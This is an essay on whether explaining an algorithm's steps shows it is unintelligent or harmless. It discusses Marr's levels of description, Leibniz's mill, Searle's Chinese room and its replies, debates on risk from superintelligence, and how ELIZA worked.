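# Does explaining how an algorithm works show that it is not intelligent or not dangerous?

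## The argument and the ideas it relies on

An algorithm is a procedure with steps exact enough that a person or a machine can follow them without judging what comes next. Since the middle of the twentieth century, programmers have written algorithms that play board games, answer questions and hold conversations. Some people think that such a program is intelligent, has goals or could do serious harm. Others respond by describing the program's steps. They say that it only searches a tree of possible moves, multiplies grids of numbers or predicts the next word, and they often treat this description as enough to refute such claims.

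Written out in full, their answer is a short argument:

1. The system does nothing but carry out steps of kind M.
2. Nothing that does only steps of kind M is intelligent (or has goals, or is dangerous).
3. So the system is not intelligent (or has no goals, or is not dangerous).

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. People state Premise 1 openly, and it is usually correct for a computer program. The argument depends mainly on Premise 2, which speakers mostly imply with the words "only", "just" and "merely". Someone who says "it's just arithmetic" states a fact about one machine and hints at a general law about arithmetic. That law needs its own defence, because a single counterexample refutes it. A guided missile, for example, is dangerous even though it only burns fuel, does arithmetic and moves its fins.

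Premise 2 is harder to defend when M covers more programs. Every program that runs on a digital computer comes down to simple operations on numbers, so if M is arithmetic, premise 2 has to hold for all of them, including those that nobody has written yet. If M is printing the same word whatever the user types, it covers very few programs, and hardly anyone would call one of those intelligent. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro writes that people too often dismiss a performance because of the process behind it, but he accepts that a particular objection to a particular mechanism can be sound.

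The phrase "nothing but" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the list of steps is complete and the system has no further ingredient, in which case premise 1 is well supported but premise 2 still needs an argument. It can also mean that no other description of the system is true, which makes premise 2 trivial but means that premise 1 assumes what is in dispute. The argument is most likely to persuade a listener who switches from one meaning to the other without noticing.

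### Levels of description

A mechanistic description is an account of a system as a series of steps or physical events, with no mention of beliefs, goals or understanding. Most systems have several true accounts, some more detailed than others, and each is a level of description.

Suppose someone types 6 + 7 into a pocket calculator. An electrician with the right instruments could describe what happens next in terms of voltages. The keys change the voltage on certain wires, transistors switch on or off, and other wires settle at a high or low voltage. A circuit designer, who counts a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, could describe the same events as operations on binary digits. The calculator holds 6 as 110 and 7 as 111 and adds them column by column from the right. In the first column, 0 and 1 give 1. In the second, 1 and 1 give 0, with 1 to carry. In the third, 1, 1 and the carried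 1 give 1, with another 1 to carry, which becomes the leftmost digit. The result is 1101, which is 13 in binary. The person using the calculator would say that it added 6 and 7.

These accounts are all true, and they are useful for different things. The voltages explain why the display fades as the battery runs down. The binary account explains why a machine that works in base 2 can make tiny errors with a number like 0.1, which has no exact binary form. The addition account lets someone who knows nothing about circuits predict that the display will show 13, on this calculator or one of a completely different make. Nobody infers from the voltages that the calculator does not add. A philosopher might object that it has no idea what a number is, but that objection rests on a view about what it takes to have an idea of something, not on the voltages.

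David Marr, who studied vision in brains and computers, gave the best-known scheme of levels in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The top level, which he called the computational theory, covers what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. The middle level covers the algorithm and how the device represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the hardware.

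Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Those conditions define addition mathematically, and someone who did not already know what a bill was for could not learn them from the wiring. Below the top level, the same computation can be done in many different ways. Marr observed that pocket calculators usually added directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers converted to binary and back. A child who adds from right to left and carries a digit may be following the same algorithm as the cash register, with quite different hardware.

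Marr considered the levels only loosely connected, so some facts are explained at one level and not at another. Afterimages, such as the spot people see after staring at a light bulb, come mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. Other schemes are possible. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, splits the hardware level into three, separating a system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interactions with its surroundings. Someone who believes that a mind needs a living body thinks that something at these lower levels matters, and Marr's scheme does not refute them. But it does rule out inferring that a system has no cognition from an account of its lowest layer. Gilestro calls this inference a level-of-description error, because such an account does not describe what the system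 does at higher levels.

### Reduction and elimination

Explaining something at a lower level sometimes shows what it consists of and sometimes shows that it does not exist. The explanation of heat did the first. Physicists applied Newton's laws to molecules moving in a container and worked out that the pressure P, the volume V and the number of molecules N obey PV = ⅔N × (average kinetic energy of a molecule). Measurements on gases had already given PV = NkT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Together, the equations imply that the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Nobody concluded from this that heat does not exist. This kind of explanation is called reduction, in which the higher-level thing turns out to consist of lower-level things and still exists.

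Suppose a door slams every night and the owner of the house blames a ghost. A visitor finds a window that does not shut properly, closes it, and the slamming stops. The draught explains the noise, so the owner has no reason left to believe in the ghost. Concluding from a lower-level explanation that the higher-level thing does not exist is called elimination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the historical examples of demons and phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. It also notes that some philosophers count elimination as a kind of reduction, but this is a difference in terminology.

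The two cases differ in whether anything in the new account does roughly what people took the old thing to do. Moving molecules do what heat did: they make a gas expand, and they pass their energy on to colder things. A draught slams doors, as the ghost was supposed to, but it is not a dead person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* draws the same contrast between light, which physicists identified with electromagnetic radiation, and demons, since nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder resembles a malevolent spirit. The line is not always sharp. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted that there was any interesting difference between identifying mental states with bodily states and dropping them in favour of bodily states. But where the line is clear, we find it by comparing the old idea with the new account. If we know only that someone has explained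 a program's behaviour, we can't tell whether the explanation identifies the program's intelligence with something in the program or shows that it has none.

### Intelligence, goal pursuit and danger

That comparison needs a reasonably definite idea of what the higher-level thing is. For intelligence, a widely used definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who surveyed definitions by psychologists and other experts and drew out what they had in common. Intelligence, they concluded, measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave the idea a mathematical form:

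Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history of what it has observed so far into a choice of action. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that could simulate that environment, and the formula gives simpler environments more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding K. No term in the formula describes how the agent works internally. Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent chooses, and they allow that it could be a human pushing buttons.

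Under this definition, a list of a system's steps can still be evidence about its intelligence if the steps limit what the system could achieve. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. A program that prints "1" every round and ignores the results therefore plays the fair game as well as possible. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and one head in only 18%. The program would keep guessing one head and lose most rounds, while a player who kept count would soon switch to guessing two. An observer who knew how the program works could predict this failure without playing the game.

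Some people think that intelligence requires understanding, and that no record of success is enough without it. Gilestro, who defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, does not claim that every legitimate use of the word must follow that definition. He asks people who think intelligence requires something more to say what that is and what evidence would bear on it, which seems fair.

Pursuing goals is different from being able to achieve them. A system is goal-directed if it would act differently when reaching the same outcome required different actions. A wind-up car rolling towards a door is not goal-directed, because it will push against a chair in its way until the spring runs down. A robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charger will go round the chair. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, though nobody could observe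 its intelligence.

A working definition of danger is the capacity and tendency to cause harm. A system's capacity depends on what it can affect, which is determined by its connections as well as its program. Its tendency is how likely it is to cause harm in the conditions in which people use it. A system can have this tendency without any wish to hurt someone.

A system often has one or two of these three properties without the rest. A lorry with failing brakes is dangerous but has neither intelligence nor goals. The vacuum cleaner pursues a goal, but it is not intelligent across many environments and poses very little danger. A heat-seeking missile pursues a goal and is very dangerous, but it would be useless at almost any other task. A brilliant adviser with neither the wish nor the means to hurt anyone may be harmless. Premise 2 therefore contains three claims, and evidence for one may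 not support the others. Consciousness, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be the system, is a separate question and is relevant only where an argument depends on it.

### Two forms of the argument

People who make the argument may be defending premise 2 in either of two ways. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish them in *Deflating Deflationism*, a paper on whether language models (neural networks trained to predict text) have mental states, but the distinction applies to any machine.

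A superfluity argument is the argument that the mechanism already explains the behaviour, so talk of a mind adds nothing. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, it succeeds only if the mechanistic and mental explanations compete, so that accepting one requires rejecting the other, and the mechanistic explanation is better.

The two conditions, that the explanations compete and that the mechanical one is better, can both hold. Imagine a shop door with a motion sensor that plays "Welcome back!" whenever a customer comes in, and a child who thinks the door recognises people. The two explanations compete because recognising people requires responding differently to familiar and unfamiliar ones, while the sensor responds the same way to anything that moves. The sensor is the better explanation because it correctly predicts that first-time visitors and stray dogs will get the same greeting. The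 calculator fails the first condition. Explaining it by voltages does not compete with explaining it by addition, so even a complete account of the voltages gives no reason to deny that it adds. A speaker could insist that explanations at different levels always compete, but would then face the brain comparison, the reply that human brains can also be described as mechanical steps.

On the second condition, people usually defend the mechanistic explanation as simpler because it does without beliefs and goals. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. An explanation that would fit any behaviour, such as "it is all matter in motion", is simple but predicts nothing in particular. This criticism seems right about one-line summaries but less fair to a full mechanistic description, since someone with the whole program,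 its inputs and enough time could work out every output exactly. Even then, they might not see what the outputs had in common, much as a stranger would not learn from a list of voltages that a calculator adds.

In an exclusion argument, the speaker claims that this kind of mechanism, or this kind of history, lacks something that a mind requires. The speaker does not have to show that two explanations compete, but must show that a mind requires the thing and that the system lacks it. (The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's "causal exclusion argument" is different. It concerns whether mental causes can contribute anything to an effect when physical causes are already sufficient for it.)

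Some properties do depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, even if no instrument can distinguish it from a real one, because the central bank did not issue it. It is much harder to say whether understanding also depends on history. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that cognitive science is advanced enough for anyone to be confident about what a mind requires, and they add that it is difficult to prove that a complicated system lacks something. Their doubts apply most strongly to broad and contested notions such as understanding. For a narrower ability, the requirement may be obvious. For example, a door cannot remember its customers unless something in it changes when they visit, and an engineer can check whether anything does.

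The two forms of the argument are not equally good at showing that an algorithm is not dangerous. An exclusion argument can work well if the system lacks the means to do harm. For example, a calculator connected only to its own display cannot open the gates of a dam. A superfluity argument gives much less reason to think a system is safe. Suppose an investigator shows that a factory robot struck a worker because of a faulty sensor, and that nobody has to suppose the robot meant to do it. She has explained the injury, but the robot remains as dangerous as it was until someone replaces the sensor.

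## Leibniz's mill and Searle's Chinese room

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and John Searle, writing more than 250 years apart, each imagined a person inside a machine to try to show that the machine lacks something a mind requires. In *Monadology*, a short essay he began in 1714, Leibniz supposed that someone had built a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, and had enlarged it in proportion until a visitor could walk in as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and never to a machine.

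Leibniz used "perception" to mean any state in which a single thing represents many things at once, and he distinguished it from consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* describes him as a panpsychist, someone who believes that everything has a mind or something like one. He denied only that an arrangement of parts could produce a mind.

### What the visitor fails to find

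In steps, the argument runs:

1. The enlarged machine contains only parts that have shapes and push one another.
2. Shapes and pushes do not explain perception.
3. If nothing in a machine explains perception, the machine does not perceive.
4. So the machine does not perceive.

Leibniz enlarges the machine only so that a visitor can see inside it. Stewart Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that people in Leibniz's time widely believed that small bodies followed the same mechanical rules as large ones, so a bigger copy would work in the same way. In a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, Leibniz instead imagined having eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of a body, and thought that this would not help explain perception either.

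Premise 3 moves from "nothing explains it" to "it does not happen", which is usually a bad inference. People saw lightning long before anyone could explain it. Leibniz agreed in his *New Essays* that we should not deny something just because we don't understand it. His defence, as Duncan reconstructs it, was that everything natural has an explanation and only miracles have none. If no mechanical explanation of thought is possible, then matter could think only by a miracle. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to mean that perception cannot be explained by shapes and pushes, not merely that nobody has explained it that way yet. Leibniz supported this by claiming that one cannot conceive of such an explanation, which is weak evidence about what later people might conceive.

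Many readers object that the visitor is looking at the wrong level. A visitor to an enlarged pocket calculator would never come across a sum, and a visitor among the molecules of a hot gas would not find a hot molecule. These examples refute the argument that a machine has no perceptions because none are visible among its parts. But Leibniz was asking for an explanation of perception, and he could fairly ask for one like those we can give of the calculator's sums by its switches and the gas's heat by its molecules.

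An engineer can now give much of that account for perception in Leibniz's broad sense. A robot vacuum cleaner that stores a map of a room has an internal state that represents many things, and the engineer can trace how the sensors produce the map and how the map controls the wheels. Leibniz addressed a simpler case when he told Bayle that a mirror perceives nothing, even if its image is very accurate. Unlike a mirror, which does nothing with its image, the vacuum cleaner uses its map to steer around furniture.

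Conscious experience is harder to explain, and no derivation of it from moving parts is generally accepted. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a visitor walking between the neurons of an enlarged brain would see, at most, squirts of neurotransmitter. Leibniz could accept this because he did not think that brains perceived either. Anyone who thinks that brains do produce experience cannot use the mill argument against computers without also applying it to brains.

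Duncan finds a different argument in the letter to Bayle. If perception is by definition the representation of many things in something without parts, then mills, mirrors and brains cannot perceive, because they all have parts. This argument does not depend on what a visitor sees, so the wrong-level objection does not affect it. But it could persuade only people who already accepted the definition, and Duncan doubts that Leibniz meant it to persuade John Toland, the materialist he was criticising. Scholars still disagree about how the mill argument works. Lodge (2014) surveyed three interpretations and added a fourth.

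In the same letter, Leibniz accepted that a machine could "produce the most wonderful things in the world", though it would never perceive them. His mill argument therefore does not limit what a machine can do.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) also accepted that the machine could perform its task. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a person will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give similar answers because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

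Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room and doing the computer's job by hand. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second comes with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and the third comes with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the first batch is the information about restaurants, the second is a story, the third is a set of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

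The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, and they would notice no difference in quality between his English and Chinese answers. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger, and he has no idea what the Chinese one is about.

Searle imagines doing the machine's work himself, rather than only observing it like the visitor to the mill, so he can report that following the program taught him no Chinese. He argued that a computer running the same program does not understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He meant this to hold for every possible program, since a person could follow the rules of any program without understanding.

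In 1984 Searle restated his case as an argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their form.
2. Minds have semantic content, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax does not amount to semantic content and is not sufficient for it.
4. So a program by itself is not sufficient for a mind.

A computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" illustrates premise 1. It responds to patterns of voltage and would respond the same way if the numerals were names of towns. The Chinese room is Searle's evidence for premise 3. His argument is an exclusion argument because he names something a mind requires and argues that a program cannot supply it.

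The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument with a cake. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody's mistake is to treat carrying out a recipe as if it were only the written recipe. A running program is likewise a physical process, in which some events cause others. Searle had an answer to this in 1980. The same program can run on electronics, on water pipes or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, so the program does not guarantee any special powers that one of these materials may have. That seems right, but it does not show that understanding needs a special material, as crumbliness needs flour, and Searle relies on the Chinese room thought experiment to show that.

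### The systems, robot and brain simulator replies

Searle had already presented the argument to AI researchers, and he answers their objections in his paper. Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. This is the systems reply, and critics of the mill likewise object that Leibniz looked at the parts rather than the whole. Searle answered by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system, and he still does not understand Chinese. Searle added that if the right inputs, outputs and program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand too.

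The problem with the first of these answers is that a person may lack abilities that a system inside him has. The philosopher Jack Copeland observed that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, which few cricketers could do on paper. David Cole, another philosopher, asked what would happen if the people outside asked personal questions in Chinese, such as "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not describe Searle's breakfast or express his opinions, because they would come from the program and its database. If anyone there understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so we cannot infer from his ignorance of Chinese that nobody there understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. It blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no reason to believe that anyone does understand. The only such reason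 offered is the quality of the answers, which Searle does not accept as evidence.

Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, and a robot could learn in a similar way. Searle noted that anyone who makes this robot reply already concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match.

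The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, and that other kinds might work. On one family of theories, a state inside a system is about kiwis if the system uses it to represent kiwis and the state has the right causal connection to them. The system does not have to know about the connection, so on these theories the man's ignorance of the camera does not matter. Searle rejected such theories and came to hold that a state with genuine meaning must at least be capable of being conscious.

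Researchers at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They asked how the speaker could understand Chinese if this program does not. Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse. The man follows instructions for turning the valves on and off until the Chinese answers come out at the far end. According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the power of real neurons to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

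The pipes are weaker evidence than the original room, because Searle could report on his own understanding in the room, while the reader can only rely on a feeling that waterworks do not think, as with Leibniz's mill. Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the original room does not understand Chinese, but they distrusted such feelings. They imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that a hand waves a magnet too slowly to make visible light, and that Searle has likewise slowed computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin doubted that speed mattered, since meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not lead us to conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

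The rainstorm comparison is not decisive either, because a program that simulates a pocket calculator gives correct sums, and an artificial heart pumps real blood. Searle has to show that understanding is more like rain than like addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether his argument is sound, and much of the disagreement is about what understanding is. If understanding consists in using symbols in ways suitably connected to the world, a programmed robot might have it. If it requires consciousness, the question is whether anything in the room is conscious, and the man can report only on his own consciousness.

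### Brains as machines that think

Searle thought it obvious that a machine can think, because we are thinking machines ourselves. He expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too. He thought other materials might also work, such as the different chemistry of Martians, but regarded this as a question for experiment, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. He even accepted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything that we can correctly describe as running a program, since that includes us. He denied only that anything could understand solely because it was running the right program. In his view, understanding comes from causal powers that brains have and programs lack.

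The Chinese room gives less support than it may seem to for the claim that a system cannot think because it only multiplies matrices. Even if the argument is sound, it shows that a particular computer understands nothing only if we add the premise that its hardware lacks the powers that produce understanding. Searle thought this premise was obviously true of the machines he discussed. But he did not say which features of neurons supply those powers, so an engineer would not know what to look for in a chip. The psychologist Howard Gardner agreed with Searle about the room but thought Searle should have given a more precise account of these powers.

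Searle also once used a superfluity argument. His critics had combined their replies into a robot with a simulated brain that behaves exactly like a person. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind, but only until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. This is less convincing than his main argument. A complete account of a person's neurons would also explain that person's behaviour, and Searle would not have concluded from it that people lack minds. He pointed out that apes and dogs are made of the same kind of stuff as we are, so we can assume that similar causes are at work in them. That is a good reason to expect dogs to have minds. We lack this reason for a robot made of something else, but that doesn't show that the robot has no mind.

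In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room because a program that could converse so well was science fiction, but language models have since made that complaint out of date. Schank's group wrote its restaurant information by hand, while a language model acquires its knowledge by training on text. This difference doesn't affect Searle's argument, since a man with enough paper and time could do the model's arithmetic without learning what any word meant. It may matter on Fred Dretske's theory that a state gets genuine content from natural selection or learning. Dretske denied that adding machines really add, but his theory seems to allow that artificial systems that learn could have genuine content.

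In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, Mark Bishop (2020) extended Searle's conclusion to neural networks and suggested that they make errors because they cannot understand anything at all. The Chinese room does not support that explanation, because Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's although he understands no Chinese. A lack of understanding, in Searle's sense, therefore need not cause mistakes. It also does not lower the room's intelligence by Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends only on what a system achieves.

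### Searle on the danger of superintelligence

Suppose that the Chinese symbols Searle receives come from a chemical plant's sensors, and the symbols he returns set its controls. A serious mistake in the rule book could then make the plant explode, whether or not anyone in the room understands the symbols. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle sits inside a giant robot, following his notebooks, and does not know that the robot is smashing much of Tokyo. His ignorance means he is not guilty of the destruction, but it does not reduce the damage.

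Searle himself drew a different conclusion in his review of *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. Bostrom had warned that machines much more intelligent than people might destroy us. Searle wrote that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us were "not a real danger", because they would have no motivation and no agency. He agreed that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or plays chess. But he argued that if we are afraid of a malicious machine, its malice has to be real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness.

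Bostrom's warning did not depend on machines being malicious, so it could hold even if Searle is right about malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes a footnote in which Bostrom set aside "true intentionality" as irrelevant to his concerns. He worried about a system that is extremely good at finding actions that lead to some outcome and is indifferent to people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained why indifference could be enough to cause harm. When a system optimises a goal that depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extreme values, and we may care about those. For example, a program told only to cut a building's heating bill might let the pipes freeze.

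MIRI also gives the example of Knight Capital, an American firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when defective code in its trading software made millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes. People could see that the software was dangerous without settling whether it had beliefs about shares. Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, wrote that Searle had the matter backwards, since the danger of AI is in its behaviour. He noted that computers that drive cars can hurt people, and that Google went to great efforts to make its self-driving cars safe.

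Searle's conclusion would be stronger if some dangerous abilities required consciousness. MIRI allows that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan, or to model other minds, as well as people do. If so, a computer without it would be less capable and probably less dangerous. But the Chinese room cannot show that unconscious machines have such limits, because Searle assumed at the start that the room's answers were perfect.

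## ELIZA and the digger wasp: two explanations that lowered estimates of intelligence

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, began his paper *ELIZA* (1966) with the saying "to explain is to explain away", which he thought applied especially well to artificial intelligence. A program could dazzle even experienced observers, but once someone explained its workings in plain language, they saw only a collection of procedures, each easy to follow. An observer would then think "I could have written that" and move the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do the same with his own program, ELIZA, which held typed conversations in English.

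Searle later named ELIZA among the programs that his Chinese room argument covered, as Shrager (2024) notes in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*. But unlike ELIZA, Searle's imaginary room gave perfect answers. Anyone who has read ELIZA's rules can work out some sentences that it will answer badly.

### How ELIZA composed a reply

ELIZA combined a general program for taking sentences apart with a script that listed keywords and what to do with each. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who encourages patients to keep talking. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats.

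Suppose a user types "It seems that you hate me". In Weizenbaum's simplified account, ELIZA produces its reply in four steps:

1. It looks up each word in its list of keywords, from left to right, and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns listed under "you", called decomposition rules, until one fits. The rule (0 YOU 0 ME) fits because each 0 stands for any number of words. It divides the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
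3. It takes a reassembly rule listed under that pattern, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), in which the 3 stands for the third part of the sentence.
4. It replaces the 3 with "hate" and prints "What makes you think I hate you".

The full DOCTOR script, which Weizenbaum printed with the paper, swaps the pronouns first. The sentence becomes "It seems that I hate you", which matches the pattern (0 I 0 YOU). The script has seven replies for that pattern and ELIZA uses them in turn, so a user who repeats the complaint gets a different answer.

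When a sentence contains several keywords, ELIZA uses the highest-ranked one. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" can outrank "I", because people who say "everybody" often have someone particular in mind. ELIZA might then reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". If it finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reuses something the user typed earlier.

That kind of reuse produced the cleverest-looking reply in the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published. A woman tells ELIZA that her boyfriend made her come here, and later that her father is afraid of everybody. When prompted for what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father, she types "Bullies." ELIZA then prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had stored a reworded copy of the sentence about the boyfriend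 because it contained the word "my", and it printed the copy because "Bullies" was not a keyword. Any other word that was not a keyword would have produced the same question. A reader who doesn't know this may well think that ELIZA had noticed a pattern in the woman's relationships with men.

### What follows from the rules

Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem interested, the foreigner asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" ELIZA follows a rule that turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means, so "I am flumpish" becomes "How long have you been flumpish".

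A polite person who had never heard the word might say the same, so this reply does not show that ELIZA does worse than a person. But the word's meaning makes no difference to ELIZA's reply, which suggests where to look for mistakes. Under the same rule, "I am forty-three years old" becomes "How long have you been forty-three years old". The DOCTOR script also has a pattern for "I am", followed by any number of words and then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The first reply on its list is "I am sorry to hear you are", followed by whichever of those four words the user typed. So a new user who types "I am not unhappy" will be told "I am sorry to hear you are unhappy".

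The simplicity of ELIZA's rules is a weak argument against its intelligence, because even the most capable program comes down to simple steps. Whether someone who reads the rules thinks "I could have written that" also depends partly on the reader. Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report, quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. A short program could also score higher than a long one on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

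Weizenbaum himself thought that a program with simple rules could understand. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he described a new version of ELIZA that could do calculations, using a script with rules for only about a dozen keywords. A user told it how to find the areas of circles, spheres and squares, said that a ball had a radius of 10, and asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. When the user said no, it asked about a sphere, and then gave the correct answer of about 1,257. Weizenbaum argued that nobody ever understands another person completely, so we should ask only whether someone understands well enough for a particular purpose. By that standard, he thought that programs like this one had understood what people told them. The small size of the script is not a reason to reject his standard as too low, though there may be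 other reasons.

A much better argument against ELIZA is that we can predict its mistakes from its rules. Under those rules, ELIZA would answer "I am not unhappy" with sympathy for the speaker's unhappiness, which someone who understood the sentence would not do. Anyone with a copy of the program can check this. The shop door that says "Welcome back!" to stray dogs fails a similar test. A programmer could add a rule for "not", but the largest list Weizenbaum had tried contained only about 50 keywords, and it would be easy to find another sentence that ELIZA mishandled. Weizenbaum remarked that the replies quickly got worse when the user stopped acting as a patient. This argument would be much weaker against a program that failed only on a few sentences its critics had spent months looking for.

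### Users who knew it was a program

Some of the people who tried ELIZA were very hard to convince that it was not human. Others knew what it was and still treated it as a confidant. Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary, who had long watched him work on the program, once asked to talk to it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well ELIZA maintained the illusion of understanding. In a 1976 book, he wrote that a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

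The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion. People want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them, and she may not have wanted her employer to read what she typed. Nobody seems to have recorded what she believed. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) describes an unsuccessful search for her name and notes that later writers often confuse her with the young woman in the sample conversation. The project also found different versions of that conversation in the archives and signs that Weizenbaum tidied it up before publication, so the published version probably shows ELIZA at its best.

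According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained how the program worked and told them that it understood nothing. This does not quite contradict the saying he began with, because a person can accept that a program understands nothing and still feel that it is listening, as people can cry at a film they know is fiction. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later described the "Eliza effect" as a tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into words strung together by a computer. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for experiments on this kind of misreading rather than as an attempt at artificial intelligence.

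Learning how ELIZA works can make it seem more dangerous. The DOCTOR script is written to keep the conversation going, even by hiding misunderstandings, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby proposed using conversational programs with real patients. Under the published rules, a patient who typed "I have stopped taking my tablets" could get the reply "Your tablets", and the program would not alert anyone. In 1966, Weizenbaum was already concerned that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and he thought ELIZA showed how easily a machine could create an illusion of judgement.

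### The wasp and the moved cricket

Cognitive scientists have often told a similar story about *Sphex*, a genus of wasps that dig burrows and stock them with paralysed prey for their young. In the usual version, a female leaves a cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to check that all is well, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. She does this every time the experimenter moves it, on one occasion forty times. Her check looked like a sensible precaution, but now looks like part of a fixed sequence in which each step triggers the next.

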